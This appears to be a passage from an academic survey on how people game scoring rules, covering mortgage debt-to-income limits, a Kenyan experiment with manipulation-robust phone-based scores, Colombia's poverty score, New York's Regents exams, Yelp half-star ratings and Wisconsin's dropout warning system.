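Bunching doesn't always involve a lie. The American government's disaster loan programme requires households to offer their home as collateral if they borrow more than a certain amount. Collier, Ellis and Keys (2023), in *The Cost of Consumer Collateral*, estimate that the median borrower would give up 40 per cent of the loan to avoid doing so. If the threshold were $25,000, such a borrower would take $25,000 even if she had wanted almost $42,000. She can't be misreporting the amount, because the lender pays it out.

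The debt-to-income ratio is harder to interpret. It is a borrower's monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, divided by her monthly income. She can lower it by borrowing less or by overstating her income, so a low ratio on file could reflect either.

An American rule that took effect in January 2014 made this ratio important. Lenders had to verify that borrowers could afford their mortgages, and a borrower could sue a lender that hadn't. Loans with ratios of up to 43 per cent, and no other risky features, automatically met the requirement. The limit didn't apply to loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy, so it mattered mainly for "jumbo" mortgages, which are too large for them to buy.

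DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2019), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, grouped jumbo loans by debt-to-income ratio in steps of one percentage point. In 2013 there were about as many loans at 44 per cent as at 43, but in 2014 there were less than half as many. Even before the rule, the number of loans dropped sharply at 45 per cent, because Fannie Mae's software rejected most loans above that ratio and many lenders applied the same limit to loans they didn't sell to Fannie Mae.

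The drop at 45 ruled out the usual way of measuring bunching, which is to draw a smooth curve through the data on either side of a threshold. Instead, they used the exempt loans to predict how many jumbo loans there would have been at each ratio without the rule:

expected loans = N × (j₂₀₁₃ + c₂₀₁₄ − c₂₀₁₃).

Here N is the number of jumbo loans in 2014 with ratios of 38 per cent or less, which the rule shouldn't have affected. For jumbo loans, j is the number at the ratio in question divided by the number at 38 per cent or less, and c is the same fraction for exempt loans. If N is 10,000, j₂₀₁₃ is 0.050, and c rises from 0.060 to 0.066, the expected number is 560. If lenders made only 250 loans at that ratio, 310 are missing. When DeFusco and colleagues tried this method on each year from 2000 to 2013, the median error was below 1 per cent.

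They found that 35 per cent of the jumbo loans expected above the 43 per cent limit in 2014 were missing. About 20 per cent had moved to the limit or just below it, and the other 15 per cent had disappeared.

Lenders seem to have caused most of this. They charged only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more interest on loans above the limit, which should have led borrowers to reduce their loans by less than half a per cent. But a typical borrower with a ratio of 45 per cent and a $622,000 mortgage had to borrow about $28,000 less, or 4.4 per cent, to get down to 43. Few people would do that to save so little interest, so many lenders probably refused to go above 43 per cent and offered a smaller loan. Lenders that relied on brokers to collect the paperwork withdrew most from lending above the limit, presumably because they would have to rely on somebody else's documents if a borrower sued.

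Some borrowers probably switched to adjustable-rate mortgages. In early 2014 these counted towards the ratio at an interest rate about one percentage point lower than a fixed-rate loan. A borrower who switched could owe the same amount on the same house and have a lower ratio, but she took on the risk that her payments would rise later. Switching doesn't require lying, but it is closer to gaming than taking a smaller loan is. When DeFusco and colleagues included adjustable-rate loans, the share that had moved below the limit rose to about a third, and the share that had disappeared fell to 10 per cent.

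The counts can't rule out overstated incomes. But the rule punished poor documentation, and a lender would have lost its legal protection if a false income was discovered, so most of the bunching more likely came from real changes in the loans.

It is less clear whether those changes made borrowers safer. Among jumbo loans from 2005 to 2008, those with ratios somewhat above 43 per cent performed no worse than those just below. If that was still true in 2014, a borrower who cut her ratio from 45 to 43 per cent became hardly any more likely to repay. Cutting it would then count as gaming under the strict definition, even though she told the truth and really did owe less.

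Jumbo and exempt loans had followed the same trend in every month before the rule, then diverged near 43 per cent in the month it took effect. Authorised-user accounts spread more slowly among young Americans, over more than a decade. Lenders could respond quickly because they knew the limit and the date in advance and could apply both to every new application, without waiting for borrowers to hear about the rule. But introducing a limit where there was none is a large change in the rule. To learn how loans respond to a small change, a regulator would have to make one, such as moving the limit from 43 to 42.9 per cent.

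## Experiments in which people were told how they are scored

A researcher can choose a scoring rule at random and randomly select which people to explain it to, whereas the loan officers at the European bank found out what would pass by trying figures on the computer. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* what they believe is the first field experiment to randomize in this way with rules designed to withstand gaming.

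### A phone app that imitated a lender

Around the time of the experiment, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a small loan outstanding from apps that score borrowers on how they use their phones. People try to game these scores. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Björkegren and colleagues built an app that collected the same kind of data and installed it on the phones of 1,557 adults in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to a prediction about them, such as their income. Participants had already reported their incomes in a survey, and making more calls doesn't raise a person's income, so any change in behaviour to raise the predicted income was gaming.

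Each week the app made every participant an offer. In control weeks it paid a flat amount. In other weeks it paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers drew the rate at random from six levels, two of them negative, so a few participants lost money each time they performed the behaviour.

The last stage ran from November 2019 to January 2020. The app now offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The actual payment was a constant plus a weighted sum of up to three behaviours, kept between 50 and 1,000 shillings. The experiment randomly varied which characteristic the app would guess, which of two kinds of rule it used, and whether the participant saw the formula.

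Participants who weren't shown the formula knew only the characteristic it scored, such as income, and the maximum payment. The others got the formula in words, along with sliders to work out what they would earn. One rule for income paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants who had seen a formula for a characteristic never later got an offer for that characteristic with the formula hidden.

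### The cost of one more text

The single-behaviour weeks allowed Björkegren and colleagues to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. Like Perdomo and colleagues in their credit simulation, they assume that the cost grows with the square of the change: doing m more of something than usual costs a typical person cm²/2. If the app pays β cents per action, her best response is

m = β/c.

A person who finds gaming easier by a factor γ does γβ/c instead. Perdomo and colleagues chose a value for the cost, but here it is estimated from the random payments. The table gives some of the estimates and the change that a payment of one cent per action should produce in a week.

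| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The order is plausible, since texts are cheap and incoming calls depend on other people, but the estimates are imprecise. A direct comparison of paid and unpaid weeks gives 24.5 extra texts for each cent of payment, with a standard error of 16. Some estimated costs, such as the one for average call length, run into the millions or higher. The estimation method pushes costs upwards when the data show little response, so a very high figure may mean only that the experiment couldn't detect a response.

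People also differed in how easy they found gaming. It was about 9 per cent easier for those who said they had advanced technical skills. When unexplained differences between people are included, it was twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

### How the costs change a rule's weights

These differences between people matter more than the average cost. Under a rule with one behaviour x and weight β, a participant adds γβ/c to x, which raises her payment by γβ²/c. If γ were 1 for everyone, every payment would rise by the same amount, and the payer could subtract that amount from the rule's constant without losing accuracy.

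Now let γ vary with standard deviation s, unrelated to people's usual behaviour or to the characteristic that the payer wants to predict. Gaming then adds a random amount to each payment, and the average squared error rises by s²β⁴/c². Without gaming, the best weight would be the ordinary regression slope b, and using another weight costs v(β − b)², where v is the variance of x. The robust weight minimises the sum

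v(β − b)² + s²β⁴/c².

Setting the slope of this to zero gives

β + (2s²/vc²)β³ = b.

If b and v are 1 and s² is ½, the robust weight is 0.85 when c is 2, 0.68 when c is 1, and 0.50 when c is 0.5. When c is 0.5, a payer who keeps the ordinary weight of 1 has an extra squared error of 2, even after correcting the constant. The robust weight reduces the extra error to 0.375, of which 0.25 comes from the poorer fit and 0.125 from gaming.

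Björkegren and colleagues solve the same problem with several behaviours and the estimated costs. Their ordinary rules come from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. For income, the two methods gave these weights, in cents per action:

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
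| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls and cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters. Its use of evening texts exposes a weakness in the method, which treats two of the behaviours as separate efforts even though sending one fewer text in the evening lowers both. The model could have included such links, but Björkegren and colleagues set them all to zero because their estimates of most were too imprecise.

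### What people did when they saw the formula

Participants who saw the formula for income made about 14 more calls a week than in control weeks and sent about 17 fewer texts. Both changes would have raised their payments, but the standard errors are 13 and 11, so neither is statistically significant. Those who didn't see it made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, which would have lowered their payments. These changes are not statistically significant either.

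Across all the characteristics, 75 per cent of the estimated changes among participants who saw the formula went in the rewarded direction, compared with 38 per cent among those who didn't. In the group that didn't see it, 21 per cent of the changes were statistically significant and in the wrong direction.

That is too many for chance alone. Participants may have shared mistaken ideas about, for example, how rich people use their phones. The timing may also explain it, because many of the control weeks came months before the secret offers, and people may use their phones differently around Christmas. If shared mistakes are the reason, the noisy response model doesn't fit these participants well, because in that model people's errors about a rule average out to zero.

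The small response to the income rule is unsurprising because changing behavior paid so little. Under the ordinary rule, the estimated costs imply that a typical participant would make 1.3 more calls, send 11 fewer texts and receive 2 more. This would earn her about 5 cents, and the effort would offset half of that. The rule starts from a constant of 301 shillings, so to reach the advertised 1,000 through calls alone, she would have to make more than 1,100 calls in a week.

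### Whether the robust rules predicted better

Björkegren and colleagues judge a rule by how much its payments differed from what each person should have received based on their true characteristic. They square the differences, average them and take the square root. The table shows this error in dollars, pooled over eight characteristics. Each figure in the last two rows is based on roughly 1,250 to 1,350 person-weeks.

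| Situation | Ordinary rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no gaming | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Model's forecast with the formula disclosed | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When the formula was disclosed, the robust rules had 11 per cent less error than the ordinary rules, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the reduction was 5 per cent and could easily be due to chance. Disclosure raised the error of the ordinary rules by 23 per cent. If a payer disclosed the formula and switched to robust rules, the error would be only 9 per cent higher than with ordinary rules kept secret.

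The gain persisted when Björkegren and colleagues excluded everyone the app had earlier paid for one of the behaviours in the rule. But they chose the characteristics partly because the two methods gave different rules for them, which they acknowledge favours cases sensitive to gaming. The gain would probably be smaller for characteristics picked at random.

Most of the rules were also not very accurate to begin with. For intelligence, the right payment was 1,000 shillings (about $10) for people who scored above the median on a test and nothing for the others. Paying everyone $5 would be wrong by $5, and the ordinary rule was wrong by $4.97 in control weeks. The experiment is therefore a better test of how much damage gaming does than of how well a robust score would select borrowers.

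The model also greatly overestimated how much disclosure would damage the ordinary rules. It predicted that their error would rise by about $4.10, but the actual rise was $0.86. Its predictions for the robust rules were much more accurate, and it ranked the disclosed rules fairly well from least to most damaged. In the paper's online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest that the method works by avoiding weights that encourage gaming, so it may not need precise estimates of the costs.

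Björkegren and colleagues' model needed to allow for differences in people's ability to game to rank the disclosed rules well. When they removed the unexplained part of these differences, the model ranked the rules no better than a forecast of no gaming. Their estimate of the size of that part did not come from the data alone, because they shrank the raw estimates by a factor that they first chose with simulations and later adjusted so that the final rules resembled the ones they had already used.

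The results have changed somewhat between versions. The 2020 text, titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, pooled only three characteristics and reported errors of $4.93 for the disclosed ordinary rules and $4.31 for the robust ones, a gain of 13 per cent. It put the loss of accuracy from disclosure with robust rules at 8 per cent. The model's forecast error for the disclosed ordinary rules, $4.34, was too low. A 2023 version was retitled *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, and "robust" has since replaced "proof".

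The experiment followed a plan that Bjorkegren and Blumenstock (2019, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*) had registered about two months before the last stage began. The main departures were a higher maximum payment, some extra characteristics and four more weeks of testing after server problems. Björkegren and colleagues also found errors in their early calculations of the robust rules, but under their final model, the median rule they had used would still achieve 90 per cent of the possible improvement.

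### Retraining with measured costs

Björkegren and colleagues used the estimated costs to simulate retraining, so the simulated response was based on measured behavior. They started with the ordinary rule, let simulated participants respond to it, refitted the rule to the new data and repeated the process. After about four rounds the retrained rules were nearly as accurate as the robust ones, but then they became less accurate. The decline was small for income, but the rule for intelligence ended up less accurate than if it had never been retrained.

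Retraining fails in an invented population with stronger gaming, where half of the people find gaming ten times as easy as the other half do. The ordinary rule puts a weight of 3.01 on the behaviour that is easiest to change, and its squared error is about 4,200 once people respond. Refitting drops that weight to −0.02 and shifts the reward to another behaviour. People then game that behaviour, and the error is about 1,500. The next refit restores the first rule, and the weights are still swinging back and forth after a thousand rounds. The robust rule has an error of 6.9.

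Each person's response in this example is a linear function of the weights, so it changes smoothly. The problem is that the response is too strong, as it was in the example where missed payments grew with the lender's own forecast. Retraining settles down, with an error of 7.2, if the payer refits on all the data collected so far, as in Farina and Perdomo's method.

### Smooth payments and smooth responses

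The single-behaviour weeks come closer than any of the lending data to measuring how a population responds to different values of θ. The researchers randomly set the payment per action, which is the weight in the rule. In the appendix, Björkegren and colleagues pool the behaviours and plot the average change against the size of the payment. The plot is roughly a straight line, but flatter where participants lost money for each action.

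If the response is linear, the population's sensitivity, ε, can be calculated from the costs. Changing the weight on one behaviour by a cent moves the average person by 1/c actions, which is also the earth mover's distance. ε is about 29 texts for each cent of weight on texts sent, and about 2 calls for each cent on calls made. A payer could therefore make the response much weaker by dropping texts from the rule.

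However, the plot can't rule out jumps. Each behaviour had only six payment rates, all multiples of a base rate, with none between four and eight times the base. A sudden rise in that gap would look like a slope. The researchers also drew a heavily smoothed curve through averages for many behaviours. Some participants may have responded only above a certain rate, and if that rate varied, the average would hide their jumps.

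A more basic problem is that the app rewarded every extra call, so even the standard model predicts a smooth response. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence against perfect best response, and the scattered changes and changes in the wrong direction support them. The absence of a spike would not support them, because the payments gave nobody a reason to stop at a particular score.

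The estimated costs imply that under the robust income rule, a typical participant would raise her predicted payment by only 1.2 cents. If the app instead paid $1 to everyone whose prediction reached a cut-off and nothing to the others, she would raise it by up to 15 cents to win, because raising the prediction by P cents costs her effort worth P²/2.4 cents. For a 15-cent increase, she would make about 15 more calls, send 40 fewer texts and also cut her evening texts. Somebody who found gaming twice as easy would raise the prediction by up to 22 cents.

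Everyone within reach of the cut-off would stop exactly there, even though their costs are the same as before. A lender that sets each customer's credit limit in proportion to a score resembles the app, but one that simply accepts or rejects applicants does not.

The experiment may also understate how strongly borrowers would respond in the long run. Payments averaged $3 to $4 a week, close to the size of a typical phone loan in Kenya, but under the income rule only a few cents of that depended on behaviour a participant was likely to change. Each offer lasted less than a week, while borrowers who faced the same score for years could find the easiest ways to change their behaviour, learn from friends or pay someone to help. The researchers partly made up for this by discussing ways to change different behaviours with participants when they joined.

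### When everyone misjudges the weights

People who see a scoring formula may still respond to it incorrectly. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh model people who misperceive how much each feature counts. These people put too much effort into some features and too little into others, which can leave the firm better or worse off than if they were fully rational. The paper's user studies support the idea that people respond to algorithms with biases of this kind.

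A shared bias can smooth out a spike without any random noise. In an invented example, a lender adds 0.8 times feature A to 0.2 times feature B and accepts anyone who scores at least 50. All applicants believe the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. They make the smallest change, measured by straight-line distance, that they think will get them to 50.

| Applicant's features | True score before | Features after | True score after |
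|---|---|---|---|
| A = 30, B = 60 | 36 | A = 39.2, B = 66.2 | 44.6 |
| A = 40, B = 40 | 40 | A = 51.5, B = 47.7 | 50.8 |
| A = 45, B = 25 | 41 | A = 60, B = 35 | 55 |

All three applicants believe their score is exactly 50. The lender rejects the first and accepts the third, who has done more than she needed to. With many applicants, the scores would spread out around the cut-off, and a graph of them might look smooth.

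The features would still show a sharp pattern, because everyone who moved would lie on the line 0.6A + 0.4B = 50. If the lender raised the cut-off slightly and people noticed, they would all move to a new line. The population would change little in earth mover's distance but abruptly in total variation. A lender that checked only the final scores could therefore miss a response that is obvious in the features.

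### Showing borrowers their own scores

Disclosure can also make people safer borrowers. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran a randomised trial with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers. The treatment group received messages telling them they could view their FICO score. These borrowers made fewer late payments than the control group, and their scores rose.

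This looks like improvement, because the score is meant to predict whether people pay on time. The score rose at least partly because borrowers got better at repaying. In a survey of some of the borrowers, those in the treatment group were less likely to overestimate their scores, so the messages may have worked by correcting overconfidence. Not everyone who gets such a message looks up their score, so the average effect probably understates the effect on those who did.

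The trial compared people with and without a prompt under the same scoring formula, so it can't show how borrowers would respond to a small change in the formula. It does show that the same formula can produce different data depending on what people know about their scores, as the Kenyan rules did when participants saw the weights. If a lender publishes its formula on the day it changes the weights, its data will therefore mix responses to the disclosure with responses to the new weights. To describe the data with a distribution map D(θ), the lender would have to include in θ what it tells applicants as well as how it scores them.

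## Scores with published cut-offs outside lending

The researchers in the Kenyan experiment decided who saw the scoring formula. Colombia's government unintentionally created a similar test in 1997, when it explained its poverty score to the local officials who collected the data.

### Colombia's poverty score

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households for a Census of the Poor. A computer program used answers to about 24 questions on subjects such as housing, schooling and income to calculate a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that the number of people dropped sharply at scores just above 47, and that the drop first appeared around the time officials received the scoring formula.

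They used the records of about 18 million people in poorer urban neighbourhoods. For each year, they fitted a line to the density of scores on each side of 47 and measured the gap between the lines at that cut-off. From 1994 to 1997 the gap was between 0.02 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998, peaked at 1.68 in 2001 and was still 1.55 in 2003. The unit appears to be the percentage of people per point of score. The gaps from 1998 onwards are large, since each point would hold about 1 per cent of people if scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100.

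The officials got the formula some time after July 1997, in a presentation and a pamphlet. The cut-off stayed at 47, so here too θ would have to include what people knew about the rule.

The formula may not be the whole explanation either. The officials already had the program that calculated the scores, so they could have tried different answers on it, much as the loan officers at the European bank did. They had less reason to do so in the early years, when many people thought an interview was enough to qualify. A mayor could win votes by holding more interviews before an election, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the 1997 vote. Camacho and Conover think voters gradually learned that they also needed a low score. Cheating therefore became more valuable at about the same time it became easier, and the yearly figures can't separate the two causes.

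An innocent explanation for the drop at 47, such as Colombia's 1999 recession, is less likely because the drop does not appear when Camacho and Conover apply the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003. Nobody could gain from a low score in those surveys.

The officials seem to have changed people's answers more often than the final scores. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the final scores, and the drop at 47 remained. They also found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with half of those in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31.

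A score of 31 is 16 points lower than anyone needed. An official who copies a ready-made set of answers does the same work whether the score comes out at 31 or 47, so he has no reason to stop at the cut-off. As a result, the number of people drops sharply at 47, and the extra people are spread over many scores below it. A researcher who looked only for a spike at 47 would miss many of them.

Camacho and Conover estimate very roughly that officials changed the scores of three million people, about a third of the number who should have qualified. The drop at 47 was larger before elections in municipalities with close mayoral races, though this result comes from only 132 observations. For the second census, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new formula and kept it secret. Camacho and Conover cite another study that found individuals manipulating that census too, so secrecy doesn't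 seem to have ended the problem.

### New York's exit exams

New York changed who graded its high-school Regents exams but kept the pass mark. Students take the exams in five core subjects, each scored from 0 to 100. They needed 65 in every subject for a Regents diploma, or 55 for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Before the change, teachers at the student's own school graded the exams. In mathematics and science, they had to grade any paper with a score from 60 to 64 a second time, so they knew which students had fallen just short of 65.

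Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1,629,910 exam papers from New York City between 2003–04 and 2009–10. They estimated how many papers would have received each score without manipulation by fitting a smooth curve (a sixth-degree polynomial) to the counts, leaving out the scores that teachers might have changed. They identified those scores in advance from the grading rules. The excluded scores were 60 to 64, just below the pass mark of 65, and any scores from 65 up that a teacher could reach by giving a failing paper one more point on a written answer.

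Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 papers scoring 60 to 64 and 200 scoring 65, but the actual counts are 500 and 680. Then there are 500 too few papers below 65 and 480 too many at 65. Dee and colleagues average the two to get 490 inflated papers, or 41 per cent of the 1,200 expected from 60 to 65. In the real data the figure was 43.9 per cent, with a standard error of 0.13, and inflated papers made up 5.7 per cent of the total. Andrews (2016) reports that a score of 65 was five times as common as 64 in English and 14 times as common in history.

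Even graders who knew the rule fully couldn't always raise a paper to exactly 65. In mathematics, a teacher could usually find enough partial credit to do so. In English, one more point on an essay typically added four points to the final score, so a 63 became a 67. Graders also left more than half of the papers in the range unchanged, whereas the standard model predicts a gap there.

In 2011 the state told schools to stop regrading papers that had narrowly failed, and manipulation fell by about 80 per cent. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools grade the papers, and manipulation disappeared. Everyone still knew that the pass mark was 65, so knowing the cut-off isn't enough to produce bunching.

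Jagadeesan and colleagues rightly conclude from the smooth scores after the reform that the standard model doesn't describe students' behaviour, but students never had the control that the model assumes. Only graders had the charts that convert raw marks into final scores, and a student can't see her mark as she writes. Like applicants who are unsure of a lender's cut-off, students could respond to the pass mark and still produce a smooth curve.

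The amount of bunching also depended on how much a cut-off mattered. Bunching at 55 shrank over the years, probably because fewer students could still graduate with that score, and there was only a little at 75 and 85, which some colleges use. The decline at 55 is the closest thing in these data to a response to a changing rule. It was gradual, but the state raised the requirements for one entering class at a time, so the total would have fallen slowly even if teachers had immediately stopped inflating the scores of students who no longer needed a 55.

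Dee and colleagues estimate that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the exam requirements for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points. The lower chance of an advanced diploma was apparently because the student moved on without learning the basics. In Hardt and colleagues' game, gaming leaves a person's true type unchanged, but here it changed outcomes that a school might want to predict.

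### Yelp's half stars

Yelp, the review site, averages a restaurant's reviews and rounds to the nearest half star, so an average of 3.74 appears as 3.5 stars and 3.76 as 4. Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, measured the value of half a star by comparing restaurants just above and just below the rounding thresholds, using 148,000 reviews of 328 restaurants in the San Francisco area. Moving from 3 to 3.5 stars raised a restaurant's chance of selling out at peak times from 13 to 34 per cent. Luca used the same method in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* and found that a full extra star raises revenue by 5 to 9 per cent, but only for independent restaurants.

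Owners therefore have a motive to post fake reviews. But Anderson and Magruder found no significant jump in the density of restaurants at the thresholds, as Jagadeesan and colleagues report.

With 328 restaurants, the test could have missed a fair amount of gaming. If their averages were spread evenly between 3 and 4.5 stars, about 33 would lie within 0.05 stars below one of the three thresholds in that range, and another 33 within 0.05 stars above. Chance could easily make these two counts differ by up to 16, so about eight of the 33 restaurants below, or a quarter, would have to cross a threshold before the difference stood out.

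Owners also have poor control over their averages. The restaurants had about 450 reviews each. A restaurant with that many would need 19 fake five-star reviews to go from 3.70 to just above 3.75. A couple of real three-star reviews could then push it back below, so a sensible owner would aim higher. A new restaurant with 20 reviews and the same average would need only one fake, which would raise its average to 3.76. Fake reviews could therefore be common without much bunching at the thresholds.

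Comparing independent restaurants with chains would be a better test. If owners game the thresholds, independents' ratings should bunch more just above them, because chains gain nothing from a higher rating.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave each middle-school student a predicted probability of graduating on time. Farina and Perdomo cite it as a real case of an outcome with a "discontinuous jump" at a cut-off. They write that schools help students with predictions at or below the cut-off, so students above it are much less likely to graduate than those at or below it.

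*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly 97 per cent of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk. For the two groups as a whole, this is the opposite of what Farina and Perdomo claim, so their claim can only hold for students very close to the cut-off.

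The system added a margin of error, usually about 0.03, to each prediction and also subtracted it, giving an upper and a lower figure. It labelled students high risk if the upper figure was below 0.785, low risk if the lower figure was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose upper or lower figure fell just on either side of 0.785. They fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side, as Camacho and Conover did with the density of scores, and measured the gap between the lines at 0.785.

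| Change of label | Distance from cut-off | Students | Effect on graduation (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 0.005 | 952 | 5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high risk | 0.01 | 1,888 | 4.8 | −2 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high risk | 0.02 | 3,461 | 2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate risk | 0.01 | 2,746 | 2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

Every interval includes zero, and Perdomo and colleagues say that the labels may have had no effect. They also found that adding the system's outputs to a model that already used the students' other data did not improve its predictions of graduation. The study is therefore weak support for a jump, although it doesn't rule out a fairly large one.

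A small effect would not be surprising. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never prescribed what schools should do with the scores. About a third of districts didn't log in to see them in a typical year.

Perdomo and colleagues plotted the number of students at each score near the cut-off to look for bunching. The counts look roughly even, though the researchers ran no formal density test. Nobody had much reason or opportunity to game this score. It combined more than 40 features, including test results, attendance and facts about the whole school. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two former students recall that many others were surprised to learn that the system existed.

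Even if the jump in graduation between neighbouring scores is real and equals the main estimate of 4.8 points, D(θ) would still change smoothly if the state moved the cut-off, as with the loans at 620. The study covers about 215,000 students, of whom 1,888 were within 0.01 of the high-risk cut-off in districts that used the system, or about 94 students for every 0.001 of score. If the state raised the cut-off by 0.001, about 94 students would go from moderate to high risk, and four or five more of them would graduate. If it raised the cut-off by 0.0001, about nine students would change labels, and on average fewer than one more would graduate.

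The jumps in Colombia and New York also do not show how the data would respond to a new cut-off, because the cut-offs of 47 and 65 did not change. If New York had raised its pass mark to 66, teachers would presumably have raised most of the bunched papers by a point. That would have changed the scores of a few per cent of all papers but raised the average by only a few hundredths of a point, which is a small change in earth mover's distance.

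| Case | Was the rule known? | Who controlled the data? | Was there a jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia's poverty score | Officials received the formula after July 1997 | Local officials | In scores at 47, from 1998 |
| New York's exit exams | Yes, but only graders had the conversion charts | Students' own schools until 2012, then outside graders | In scores at 55 and 65, until the reforms |
| Yelp ratings | Yes | Mostly customers, though owners could add fake reviews | None significant in ratings, but a clear one in sold-out tables |
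| Wisconsin's dropout warnings | Many students didn't know the system existed | Schools and the state | None visible in scores, and an uncertain one in graduation |
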